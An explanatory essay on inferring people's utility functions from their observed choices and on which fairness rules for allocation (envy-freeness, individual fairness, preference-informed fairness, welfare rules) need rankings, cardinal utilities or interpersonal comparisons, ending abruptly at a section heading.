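# Learning People's Utility Functions from Their Choices for Fair Decisions and Allocation

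## Preferences, utilities and the proposal to learn them from choices

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe and assess choices. More recently, some computer scientists have wanted to use them to check whether an automated decision treats people fairly. The best known of the rules they have in mind is envy-freeness, which counts an allocation as fair only if nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own. Applying this rule requires knowing what people prefer and, for many allocations, how strongly. Asking everyone takes a long time and produces unreliable answers, so several researchers have proposed inferring utilities from the choices people make.

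For example, a city may have apprenticeships and training courses to give out, but too few for all its applicants. Each applicant gets an apprenticeship, a course or no place. One applicant ranks the apprenticeship above the course and the course above no place. The city knows this ranking, but not whether she thinks the course is nearly as good as the apprenticeship or barely better than no place.

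### From a ranking to a scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude, in which a person takes one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. Decision theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. A common defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money for nothing. If she would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, she ends up with A again and less money.

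Researchers disagree about what preferences are, and this directly affects whether one can learn them by watching people. Many economists hold a "revealed preference" theory, on which preferences merely represent how a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Choices reveal preferences almost by definition on the first view, but on the second this is an empirical claim that could be false. Envy seems to involve preferences in the second sense, since an applicant who would rather have her neighbour's place envies him even if she never gets to choose between his place and her own.

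If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, an ordinal utility function can represent them. It gives the preferred option in any pair the higher number, but the sizes of the gaps between numbers have no meaning. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 therefore represent the applicant's preferences as well as 10, 9 and 0 do.

Ordinal numbers stop being useful once risk comes in. Suppose the applicant can have the course for certain or take an even chance of the apprenticeship, with no place if she loses. The standard way to value a risky option is by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Three sets of numbers that all respect her ranking give three different answers:

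| Apprenticeship, course, no place | Course for certain | Even chance of apprenticeship or no place |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 9 | 5 |

To settle the matter, the city needs a cardinal utility function, one in which the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. It can set the utility of the apprenticeship to 1 and the utility of no place to 0. The course then has an unknown utility v between 0 and 1.

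Fairness rules face the same difficulty, because an allocation may also involve chance. Suppose the applicant gets the course, and her neighbour gets a lottery with a 60% chance of an apprenticeship and otherwise nothing. His lottery is worth 0.6 to her, so she envies him if v is below 0.6 but not if it is above. We cannot tell which from her ranking alone. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) considers stochastic domination, a way of comparing lotteries that uses only the ranking. Under it, one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level. Here, the course gives a better chance of getting at least a course, while the lottery gives a better chance of an apprenticeship, so neither dominates and this method cannot compare them.

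### Measuring v with a gamble

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps using the risks a person will accept. Researchers now call the procedure the standard gamble. In the city's case it offers the applicant a choice between:

- the course for certain, and
- a lottery with probability p of the apprenticeship and probability 1 − p of no place.

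When p is close to 1 she should take the lottery, and when p is close to 0 she should take the course. Somewhere in between is a value of p at which she does not mind which she gets. At that point the two options have equal expected utility, so

v = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If she is indifferent at p = 0.75, the course has a utility of 0.75, three quarters of the way from getting no place to getting the apprenticeship.

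People cannot usually name their indifference point, so the interviewer repeats the question with different values of p. If the applicant takes the course at p = 0.5 and the lottery at p = 0.75, her v lies between those two numbers. If she takes the course again at 0.625, v lies between 0.625 and 0.75. This method is called binary search, and each further question can halve the interval. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, report that interviewers more often use titration, which means lowering p in small steps until the answer changes. They also cite research showing that the final number depends on which sequence the interviewer uses. Answers become less reliable near the indifference point, which is where the interviewer needs to ask questions to estimate v precisely.

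All of this assumes that the applicant values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and some further principles about lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was the city's, and nothing about the applicant forced it. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, both the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. If u is a cardinal utility function for some person, then so is

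u′ = a × u + b, for any b and any positive a.

With a = 80 and b = 20, no place gets 20, the apprenticeship gets 100, and a course with v = 0.75 gets 80. The expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way, so the order of the lotteries does not change. The distance from no place to the course, divided by the distance from no place to the apprenticeship, also stays the same under any such change. This ratio is v, so v is a fact about the applicant, while the 1 and the 0 only set the scale.

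Equal numbers for two people therefore do not mean equal satisfaction. Two applicants may both have v = 0.75 for the apprenticeship even if one would be thrilled to get it and the other considers it only the best of several poor options. Saying which of them gains more requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's utility is higher or lower than another's, and the standard gamble provides no basis for one. Envy-freeness does not require this comparison because it only compares an applicant's utility for her own outcome with her utility for someone else's.

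### Asking people and observing them

The standard gamble is a form of elicitation, which means learning preferences by asking questions. Chajewska and colleagues worked on medical decisions, where a typical question describes a disabling condition and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. They list several problems with elicitation. Different techniques give very different results for the same person. People need training before they can answer, and a significant share still contradict themselves. There can also be many outcomes, each of which needs its own series of questions. In their prenatal testing case, more than 70 outcomes remained after they had removed the impossible and very unlikely ones.

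Faced with this difficulty, clinicians had often used a single "universal" utility function for all patients, and so recommended prenatal testing to every woman over 35. But in the model that Chajewska and colleagues analysed, the best decision depended heavily on how the woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. To ask each patient fewer questions, they started with a prior, which is a probability distribution over utility functions before anything is known about the particular person. They suggested estimating it from databases of other patients' utilities. Their program then picked the question that would most improve the decision, updated the distribution based on the answer, and stopped once the expected loss from deciding without asking more was small enough.

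Work on fair allocation faces the same obstacle. According to Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, most of this work assumes that people can report exact values for the items being divided, although doing so is tiring and prone to error. In one of their procedures, people only compare items. A statistical model estimates values from the comparisons, and the estimates determine the allocation. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) goes further by not requiring people to state their preferences in full. An algorithm proposes an allocation, receives feedback on who is unhappy with it, and tries again. In the version with the most feedback, the algorithm is given every pair in which one person would envy the other no matter which single item was removed from the other's bundle. It can then reach an allocation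 with no such envy in a manageable number of rounds. The paper calls it risky in practice to rely on everyone to reveal all their envy.

The city can also learn about v from the applicant's past choices, without interviewing her. Suppose its records show that last year she turned down a course to enter a draw that gave her a 40% chance of an apprenticeship and no place if she lost. If she knew the odds and chose the option with the higher expected utility, her v is at most 0.4. Had she accepted the course, v would be at least 0.4. The arithmetic is the same as in the standard gamble, but the city did not set the probability, cannot repeat the question at 0.5, and has to assume that she understood the draw as its records describe it. However, the decision had real consequences for her, and the city can gather this kind of information about thousands of people without taking up their time.

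The allocation process itself can also produce choices to learn from. Kim and colleagues assume in their main results that the decision-maker already knows everyone's preferences, but they suggest as future work that a system handling people one by one might discover those preferences as it goes. They note that such a system would have to try things out on people to learn what they like, which may conflict with treating them fairly in the meantime.

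### The proposal

*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2018) proposed envy-freeness as a standard for algorithms that assign people to outcomes, such as programs that choose which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. In the paper's model, every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every outcome. The algorithm may give a person a probability distribution over outcomes, which the person values at its expected utility. In an example about credit card advertising, Bob may see an offer with worse terms than Alice's, but this is not unfair if he is more interested in the card he was shown, perhaps because its rewards suit him better.

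Balcan and colleagues argued for envy-freeness partly by comparing it with an earlier rule from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Applying that rule requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. Balcan and colleagues thought even a credible approximation of such a measure unrealistic, because it is unclear what examples anyone would learn it from. Envy-freeness instead requires people's utility functions, but they wrote that "we do not view this assumption as a barrier to implementation". Their first reason was that techniques for learning utility functions already exist. They cited three papers, including one from 2001 by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, whose method infers utilities from observed behaviour. Their second reason was that in advertising, the expected click-through rate, the share of viewers who click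 on an advertisement, is an "excellent proxy" for utility.

Balcan and colleagues keep the claim in the version they published in 2019, but they now call clicks only a "good proxy". Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah repeat the claim in a stronger form in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. They say an advantage of envy-freeness is that it requires only utility functions, which one can easily learn from people's actions. They also cite the 2001 method.

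None of these authors learned anyone's utilities. The theorems of Balcan and colleagues begin with a sample of people whose utility functions the algorithm already has. For the experiments in the 2019 version they had to invent both the people and the utilities, because standard datasets do not contain utility functions. The claim that utilities are within reach therefore depends on the work they cite, and on some steps between that work and a fairness rule that they did not write down. Made explicit, the argument is roughly this:

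1. People's choices reveal their utilities.
2. The resulting estimates are accurate enough for the fairness rule.
3. The estimates are similarly accurate for different groups of people.
4. Therefore a decision-maker can enforce the rule by learning utilities from choices.

The premise about choices lets the city infer v ≤ 0.4 from a refused course. It covers what the applicant knew, which options she really had, and how reliably she picks the better one.

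The accuracy needed depends on the allocation. In the earlier example, the neighbour has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship. Suppose the applicant's true v is 0.55 but the city estimates it at 0.65. The city concludes that she prefers her course, but in fact she envies him. If his ticket had carried a 30% chance, the same error would have made no difference.

The premise about groups is needed because a small average error can hide large errors for some people. It would be redundant if every estimate were accurate enough. For example, the city's estimates might be off by at most 0.02 for applicants who grew up there and have long records, but by as much as 0.2 for recent arrivals. If the city ran the same check on everyone and found no envy, the result would be fairly reliable for the long-standing residents, but many of the newcomers could still envy their neighbours without the city knowing.

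## Fairness rules that depend on what people prefer

Envy-freeness is one of several rules the city could adopt, and each requires different information about the applicants. Some need only rankings, while others need v or a way to compare one applicant's satisfaction with another's. The rule that Balcan and colleagues hoped to replace uses no information about preferences.

### Individual fairness

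In 2010 the Wall Street Journal reported that a tracking network was sorting website visitors into 66 categories, and that Capital One used the categories to decide which credit cards to show each visitor. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed a rule, individual fairness, to stop such systems from steering minorities towards worse offers. It requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes.

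To state it exactly, they assume a similarity metric d, which gives every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1. A policy π gives each person i a lottery over outcomes, π(i). The policy is individually fair if, for every pair i and j,

D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j),

where D measures how far apart two lotteries are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities. Suppose one applicant has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship and a 40% chance of no place. Another has a 50% chance of an apprenticeship, 10% of a course and 40% of no place. The distance between their lotteries is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, so the city may treat them this way only if the metric puts them at least 0.1 apart.

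The city can always satisfy the rule by giving everyone the same lottery. It can usually do better by choosing the fair policy that best serves its own aims, such as having few apprentices drop out. The rule does not depend on what the applicants want.

The metric is hard to obtain. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also called justifying access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. This difficulty led Balcan and colleagues to propose envy-freeness. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) partly addresses it by asking a panel of experts to score the similarity of a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, but it can support a weaker guarantee. Experts who disagree about what makes two applicants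 similar would still give different scores.

### Envy-freeness

A policy is envy-free if, for every pair i and j,

u_i(π(i)) ≥ u_i(π(j)).

Both sides use person i's utility function, so the rule does not require comparing utilities between people. Changing the zero or unit of u_i changes both sides in the same way, so the city could use a different scale for each applicant.

If every outcome is certain, rankings are enough to check the rule. With lotteries the city usually needs cardinal utilities, and Balcan and colleagues show that lotteries can matter a great deal to the decision-maker. In a version of their example, a website wants to show advertisement A to one visitor and C to another. The first visitor values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.1. The second values C at 1 and the others at 0. If the website shows each visitor the advertisement it intends, the first envies the second because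 she prefers C to A. Each departure from the website's plan gives it a loss of 1, so removing the envy without randomising means a loss of at least 1. But the website can show the first visitor B 10% of the time and A otherwise. Her expected utility is then 0.1, the same as her utility from C, so she no longer envies the second visitor, and the website's expected loss is 0.1. To find this lottery, the website has to know that C is worth a tenth as much to her as B, which her ranking does not reveal.

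Requiring that nobody envies anybody is strict when there are thousands of people, many of whom the decision-maker has not yet met. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define an approximate form with two tolerances, for which they prove results about learning from a sample. A policy is (α, β)-envy-free if, for two people i and j drawn at random,

Pr[u_i(π(i)) < u_i(π(j)) − β] ≤ α.

With β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the first person envies the second by more than 0.1.

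This form again depends on how utilities are scaled. Multiplying an applicant's utilities by ten turns envy of 0.05 into envy of 0.5, which exceeds the tolerance. On the city's scale, β = 0.1 is a tenth of the difference between an applicant's utility for the apprenticeship and their utility for no place. Using the same β for everyone is a reasonable convention, but it does not show that envy of 0.1 is equally bad for two people.

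The probability α is also taken over pairs of applicants, so a policy can pass with α = 0.05 even if one applicant in twenty envies everyone else. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) uses separate tolerances for how many people are envious and how many others each person may envy. An auditor can then be strict about the number of envious people and lenient about how many others each of them envies.

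### One good outcome and one bad one

Showing someone an online advertisement does not use it up, so a website can always avoid envy by showing everyone their favourite. The rule only has an effect when the website would earn more by doing something else. The city cannot give everyone their favourite, because it has fewer apprenticeships than people who want them.

Suppose the city runs no courses this year and has 10 apprenticeships for 100 applicants, all of whom want one. An applicant whose chance is lower than someone else's will envy that person, however much she values the apprenticeship. To prevent envy, the city must give everyone the same chance, at most 10%, so it cannot take qualifications into account. Learning the applicants' utilities does not help, because the result is the same for every utility function that ranks an apprenticeship above getting no place.

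Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this. They say equal chances are "clearly" not a reasonable constraint when predicting whether a borrower will default or whether an offender will commit another crime. They recommend envy-freeness for settings where people want different things. This seriously limits its use by public bodies, which often hand out things that nearly everyone wants, such as loans, school places or housing.

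Adding a second kind of place helps only if people disagree about which is better. Suppose the city has one apprenticeship and one course for two applicants. Both prefer the apprenticeship, but the course is worth 0.8 to the first applicant and only 0.3 to the second. If the city fills both places, the only envy-free policy is to toss a coin for the apprenticeship, even though the first applicant would give up much less by taking the course.

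### Preference-informed individual fairness

Kim and colleagues think that individual fairness and envy-freeness are each too strict, and they use a university career expo to show why. Three students, similarly qualified judging by their computer science grades, want interviews with software companies. The first prefers company X, then Y, then Z. The second prefers Y, then Z, then X, and the third prefers Z, then X, then Y. The university could give all three their first choice, but this would violate individual fairness, which requires that similar students get similar chances of meeting each company. If students are split equally among three favourite companies and care only about their favourite, the best policy that treats them all alike achieves a third of the maximum total utility.

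A fourth student has the same preferences as the first but much lower grades, and she gets no interview. She envies the first student, so the allocation is not envy-free. Kim and colleagues still consider it fair, especially if interviews are limited, and do not see her disappointment as evidence of discrimination, because the difference in grades is a relevant reason for treating the two students differently.

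Their own rule, preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF), allows both the first choices and the refusal. For every person i and every other person j, there must be some alternative lottery p that satisfies two conditions:

- D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and
- u_i(π(i)) ≥ u_i(p).

The first condition means that the university could have given p to i without treating her unfairly relative to j. The second means that i likes what she actually gets at least as much as p. When the first student compares herself with the second, p can be an interview with Y, and she prefers her interview with X. For the fourth student, p can be no interview, provided she is far enough from the others under the metric.

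PIIF also changes the value of v that the city needs to find in the earlier example, where the applicant gets a course and her neighbour has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship and otherwise no place. The total variation distance between their lotteries is 1, since they have no outcome in common. Suppose the metric puts the two people 0.2 apart. Then:

- Individual fairness forbids the allocation whatever v is, because 1 is more than 0.2.
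- Envy-freeness requires that v is at least 0.6 for her.
- PIIF requires that v is at least 0.4 for her. The city may move 0.2 of the neighbour's probability from the apprenticeship to no place, which leaves a 40% chance of an apprenticeship as the alternative p.

The city must also run the PIIF check for the neighbour. His alternative can be an 80% chance of a course, so his utility of 0.6 must be at least 0.8 times the value he puts on a course. The allocation passes his check if he values a course at 0.75 or less.

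Any policy that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies PIIF. Under individual fairness, p can be i's own lottery, and under envy-freeness it can be j's. If the metric assigns distance 0 to every pair of people, PIIF becomes envy-freeness.

However, PIIF requires a similarity metric as well as preferences, so it will not satisfy anyone who shares Balcan and colleagues' doubts about finding one. If the only outcomes are getting the apprenticeship or not, and everyone wants it, PIIF is the same condition as individual fairness, which requires that applicant i's chance be no more than d(i, j) below applicant j's. The city does not have to give everyone equal chances, but only because someone has specified which applicants differ and by how much.

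Kim and colleagues also offer a stricter version that uses only rankings, in which i's lottery must stochastically dominate p. Giving the applicant the course would fail this version whatever her v, because every p close enough to her neighbour's lottery includes at least a 40% chance of the apprenticeship, and she would have no chance of it. The city would not need to estimate v, but it would have to reject some allocations she is happy with.

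A simpler way to combine the two ideas is to allow i to envy j by up to d(i, j). Kim and colleagues also define this rule, which they call metric envy-freeness, but suspect it is too permissive. In their example, two people are 0.5 apart. Each values one outcome at 1 and the other at 0.5, and they have opposite favourites. The rule allows the decision-maker to give each person the outcome they like less, even though swapping would make both better off. PIIF rules this out. Metric envy-freeness also requires utilities and distances between people to be in the same units, and it is hard to see what would justify any particular conversion between them.

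Neither PIIF nor envy-freeness guarantees good outcomes. Suppose all of a website's visitors are similar and value only the first of its three advertisements. The website earns most by showing half of them the second advertisement and half the third. Nobody envies anyone, because none of them values either advertisement. If the website had to treat everyone alike, it would earn most by showing the advertisement they value. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of welfare as a separate requirement where this is a concern. They also accept that in some legal settings fairness may mean treating people as equals even when this goes against their preferences, and they do not apply PIIF there.

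### Preferences of groups

Other researchers have applied envy-freeness to groups, such as men and women, instead of individuals. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, consider decisions with a good and a bad outcome, such as granting or refusing a loan. They define a group's benefit as the share of its members who get the good outcome. The decision-maker may use a different classifier for each group, and two rules limit how it does so:

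- Preferred treatment requires that each group gets at least as much benefit from its own classifier as it would from any other group's.
- Preferred impact requires that each group gets at least as much benefit as it would from a classifier that gave all groups equal shares of the good outcome.

Neither rule involves learning anyone's utilities. Zafar and colleagues assume that everyone wants the good outcome and count how many people get it. Suppose the city's classifier for newcomers gives apprenticeships to 10 of them, and the classifier for long-standing residents would have given apprenticeships to 8 of them. The newcomers as a group then have preferred treatment. But the 8 may be entirely different people from the 10, in which case each of the 8 would rather have had the residents' classifier. Zafar and colleagues recognise that individuals may disagree with their group and leave individual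 preferences for future work. Balcan and colleagues object to group rules for this reason, saying that the outcome can be "patently unfair to individuals".

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) take medicine as their main case and assume that people prefer more accurate models. They require each group's model to be at least as accurate for that group as a single model trained on everyone, which they call rationality, and as any other group's model, which is their version of envy-freeness. In their example, the same symptoms point to opposite diagnoses in two groups. Separate models are wrong for 33% of each group. A single model learns the pattern of the slightly larger group and is wrong for about two thirds of the other. Requiring a single model to be equally accurate for both groups brings the error to 50% for each, which is worse for both than separate models.

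Hospitals and companies often do not have the data on gender or ethnicity that this approach needs. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train an algorithm that forms its own groups of people and fits a model for each group. They keep the two conditions of Ustun and colleagues, and note that their definition does not require every individual to prefer their assigned model. Because the algorithm chooses the groups, meeting the conditions for those groups does not guarantee that they hold for women or any other group that someone outside the system might care about.

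Hossain and colleagues found a loophole in the group rules of both Zafar and Ustun. Suppose everyone wants a loan, and a bank gives one to everybody in group H and nobody in group G, although the two groups are equally deserving. The classifier for H can contain a hidden test that recognises members of G and refuses them. Members of G would then gain nothing by switching to it, so formally they do not envy group H. Hossain and colleagues instead compare the outcomes people actually receive. Their rule requires members of G to have, on average, at least as much utility for their own outcomes as for those given to members of H, so the bank would fail it.

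However, averaging utilities across a group requires interpersonal comparison, unlike envy-freeness between individuals. Suppose G has two members. One would gain 0.3 by getting a typical H outcome, and the other would lose 0.4. The average is −0.05, so the group is not envious. If the city halves the second person's scale, which changes nothing about his preferences, he loses only 0.2, so the average becomes +0.05 and the group is envious. Hossain and colleagues know that researchers on fair division usually avoid averaging utilities for this reason. They reply that in machine learning one can often read utility as a probability of getting the preferred outcome or as a financial gain, which puts people on the same scale. Sums of money are easy to compare, but £1,000 may matter much more to one person than to another.

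### Equal utility

Equal utility, which economists call equitability, requires that for every pair i and j,

u_i(π(i)) = u_j(π(j)).

Equal utility covers cases that envy-freeness misses. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, one person values outcome A at 1 and B at 0, and another has the opposite values. If both get B, neither envies the other because they have the same outcome, but one has his favourite and the other has nothing she values. This is unfair under equal utility, and many people would find that verdict more natural.

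The formula contains two people's utility functions, so the result depends on how the city sets their scales. Two applicants who each get a course and have the same v have equal utility on the city's scale, but they would not if the city changed the zero or unit for one of them. The city cannot tell from their choices which scale is right. To apply the rule, it has to decide that getting no place leaves both applicants equally badly off, and that getting an apprenticeship instead is worth the same to both.

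Equal utility can also make some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose the apprenticeships have run out, but there are enough courses for everyone. The first applicant's v is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5. Envy-freeness allows both to have the course. Equal utility requires the city to take something away from the first applicant, because it has nothing better to offer the second. For example, it could give the first applicant only a 5 in 9 chance of the course, which lowers her utility to 0.5. Do and colleagues make this criticism of audits that check whether a recommender system satisfies all its users equally. Since some users have tastes that are easier to serve, equality generally means lowering the utility of the best-served users "for the benefit of no one".

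The names of these rules can be misleading. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses "envy-free fairness" to mean a limit on the difference between groups' average utilities. This is an approximate form of equal utility between groups and requires the same utility comparisons.

### Welfare rules

Instead of imposing a condition on pairs of people, a welfare rule ranks whole allocations by a single number. Three common choices are:

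- the sum of everyone's utilities, which utilitarians favour;
- the utility of the worst-off person, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls; and
- the product of everyone's utilities, called Nash welfare.

In the earlier example, two applicants value the course at 0.8 and 0.3. If the first gets the course and the second the apprenticeship, their utilities are 0.8 and 1. If they swap, their utilities are 1 and 0.3. All three rules favour the first allocation. Its total utility is 1.8, compared with an expected 1.55 for the coin toss that envy-freeness requires, but the first applicant envies the second.

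Whether the rules agree depends on the scales. The table shows who gets the course when the city changes one applicant's scale without changing any preferences.

| Change of scale | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | First | First |
| Multiply the first applicant's utilities by 5 | Second | First | First |
| Multiply the first applicant's utilities by 0.1 | First | Second | First |
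| Add 3 to the second applicant's utilities | First | Second | Second |

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) shows that changing the zero of one person's utility scale never affects the ranking by sums, but changing the unit can. The ranking by products can change with the zero but not with the unit, and the worst-off rule is sensitive to both. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of comparison. The worst-off rule needs level comparisons, which are about whether one person is at least as well off as another. The sum needs unit comparisons, which are about how large one person's gain is relative to another's. Zero comparisons are about whether a person is above or below some meaningful zero.

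Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons between people make sense. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", with John Harsanyi, who argued in 1955 that one can compare utilities and should add them up. People make rough comparisons all the time, as when they give a seat to someone who looks exhausted. But they rely on evidence of how the other person is doing, which a record of the lotteries she accepted does not contain.

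Without such evidence, one option is to give everyone's utilities the same range, as the city does. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), this prevents people from dominating the sum by reporting very high utilities, but critics can still object that adding the rescaled utilities compares people. The comparison assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so an applicant with three other offers and one with none would both have a range of 1.

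The product does not require a common unit, which is why *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) recommends it. The paper objects to the usual description of Nash welfare as a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because making that trade-off already assumes that one can compare utilities between people. But the product needs a suitable zero for each person. If having no place is worth 0, one applicant without a place makes the whole product 0, so all allocations that leave someone out are rated equally bad. With fewer places than applicants, the city could not use the rule to choose between allocations unless it used lotteries or moved the zero. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) moves it by raising estimated utilities to a minimum of 1 before multiplying. This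 makes the calculation possible, but moving a zero can change who gets what, as the last row of the table shows.

The applicants' choices can at best tell the city each person's v. This is enough for some rules, but others need a further judgement that the city has to make on different grounds:

| Rule | Are rankings enough? | Cardinal utilities | Interpersonal comparison of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
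| Individual fairness | Not needed | Not needed | None, but needs a similarity metric |
| Envy-freeness | Yes, if outcomes are certain | Needed for lotteries | None |
| Envy-freeness with a tolerance β | No | Needed | A convention for what β means for each person |
| PIIF | Only for the stricter version | Needed otherwise | None, but needs a similarity metric |
| Group rules that assume what people prefer | Assumed in advance | Not needed | Counts every member equally |
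| Group envy-freeness using average utility | No | Needed | Units |
| Equal utility | No | Needed for lotteries | Levels |
| Sum of utilities | No | Needed | Units |
| Worst-off person | No | Needed for lotteries | Levels |
| Product of utilities | No | Needed | None, but needs a meaningful zero for each person |

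## Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit's method

Balcan and colleagues wrote that techniques for learning utilities already exist, citing Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit's *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001) among other papers. Its method finds the utility functions under which someone's recorded decisions would have been the best ones available, then uses a prior to pick one of these functions. The following account of the mechanism comes from Hansen, Lok and Poulsen's *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (2005), a student report from Aalborg University that extends the method.

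### From choices to inequalities

The method starts from a decision tree, a diagram of everything that could happen in a decision problem. The tree branches wherever the person chooses between options and wherever the next event depends on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. The observer knows the whole tree, including the probability of each chance event, but not the person's utilities for the outcomes.

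Suppose an option leads to outcomes with utilities v₁, …, vₘ, and their probabilities are p₁, …, pₘ. Its expected utility is

p₁v₁ + … + pₘvₘ.

Since the probabilities are known numbers, this is a linear function of the unknown utilities. If the person picks this option over another with probabilities q₁, …, qₘ, and she maximises expected utility, then

(p₁ − q₁)v₁ + … + (pₘ − qₘ)vₘ ≥ 0.

Each decision gives one such inequality for every option she turned down. The method can also treat the utility of an outcome as a weighted sum of smaller parts, called subutilities. For example, the value of a place might depend on its pay, hours and location. The inequalities remain linear, and a choice between two places gives some information about every other place that shares a feature with them.

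Suppose the city has records of two choices by one applicant. In the first year she took a course rather than enter a draw with a 40% chance of an apprenticeship and otherwise no place. In the second year she entered a draw with a 70% chance rather than take the course. With the apprenticeship at 1 and no place at 0, the two choices show that

- v ≥ 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and
- v ≤ 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

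Her feasible set contains all the utility functions under which both choices would have been best for her, so it is every v from 0.4 to 0.7. If the city also found that she had once taken the course over a 30% draw, it would learn nothing new, because she would do that at any v in this range.

Choices can also give information about outcomes that the person was never offered for certain. Suppose a second course, in bookkeeping, is worth w to her. She chooses the original course over an even chance of the apprenticeship or the bookkeeping course, so v ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w. Since v is at most 0.7, w is at most 0.4. And since w cannot be below 0, v is at least 0.5, which narrows the range for the original course too. On a graph of v against w, the feasible set is now a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0.4). Each informative choice cuts off another part of the set along a straight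 line, or along a flat surface if there are more unknowns.

If the observer fixes no end points for the scale, a utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, because no option is ever better than another. Hansen and colleagues exclude this function by requiring the chosen option to be strictly better than the alternatives. But this still allows functions that give every outcome almost the same number, since shrinking all the gaps between someone's utilities in proportion does not change her choices. The city avoids the problem by fixing the apprenticeship at 1 and getting no place at 0, which it can do only because it already knows that she prefers the apprenticeship.

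### Picking one function from the feasible set

The applicant's two recorded choices fit v = 0.45 as well as they fit v = 0.65. This may not matter if the aim is only to predict what she will do in similar situations. Hansen and colleagues had such uses in mind, including marketing a product and making a computer game anticipate its player. But it can matter a great deal for envy-freeness. If the neighbour from the earlier case has a 60% chance of an apprenticeship, she envies him at 0.45 but not at 0.65. Sometimes the feasible set is enough to settle the question. The city could be sure that she did not envy him if his chance were 40% or less, and that she did if it were above 70%.

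To get a single answer, the 2001 method assumes a prior and looks for a function in the feasible set that is likely under it. With a uniform prior, every v from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. The choices rule out everything below 0.4 and above 0.7 and leave the rest equally likely, so no value is the most likely. The city can use the mean instead, (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55.

The mean of v is the right value to use if the city has to choose a lottery on the applicant's behalf. Because expected utility is linear in v, the lottery that is best on average over the possible values of v is also the best at the mean. But whether she envies a neighbour is a yes-or-no question, and the answer at the mean can be wrong. At the mean of 0.55, she envies a neighbour who has a 60% chance, but there is a one in three probability that her v is above 0.6 and she does not.

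The estimate also depends on the prior, especially when there are few observed choices. The table compares the uniform prior with one whose density rises linearly from zero at v = 0 and one whose density falls linearly to zero at v = 1.

| Prior | Mean before any choices | After she takes the course over a 40% draw | After she also prefers a 70% draw to the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
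| Rising | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Falling | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The three estimates differ by at most 0.03 after two choices, but by up to 0.14 after one. A city that used different priors for different groups could therefore give quite different estimates to two applicants with the same short record.

FLUF, a variant of the method that Hansen and others developed in 2004, doesn't use a prior. It picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the feasible set. When v is the only unknown, the centre is again 0.55. In the triangle from the bookkeeping example, it is about v = 0.62 and w = 0.08, while the mean under a uniform prior is about v = 0.63 and w = 0.13. FLUF stays away from the edges because the calculated feasible set is often too large, and functions near its edges are the most likely to be included by mistake.

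### Later decisions that the observer did not see

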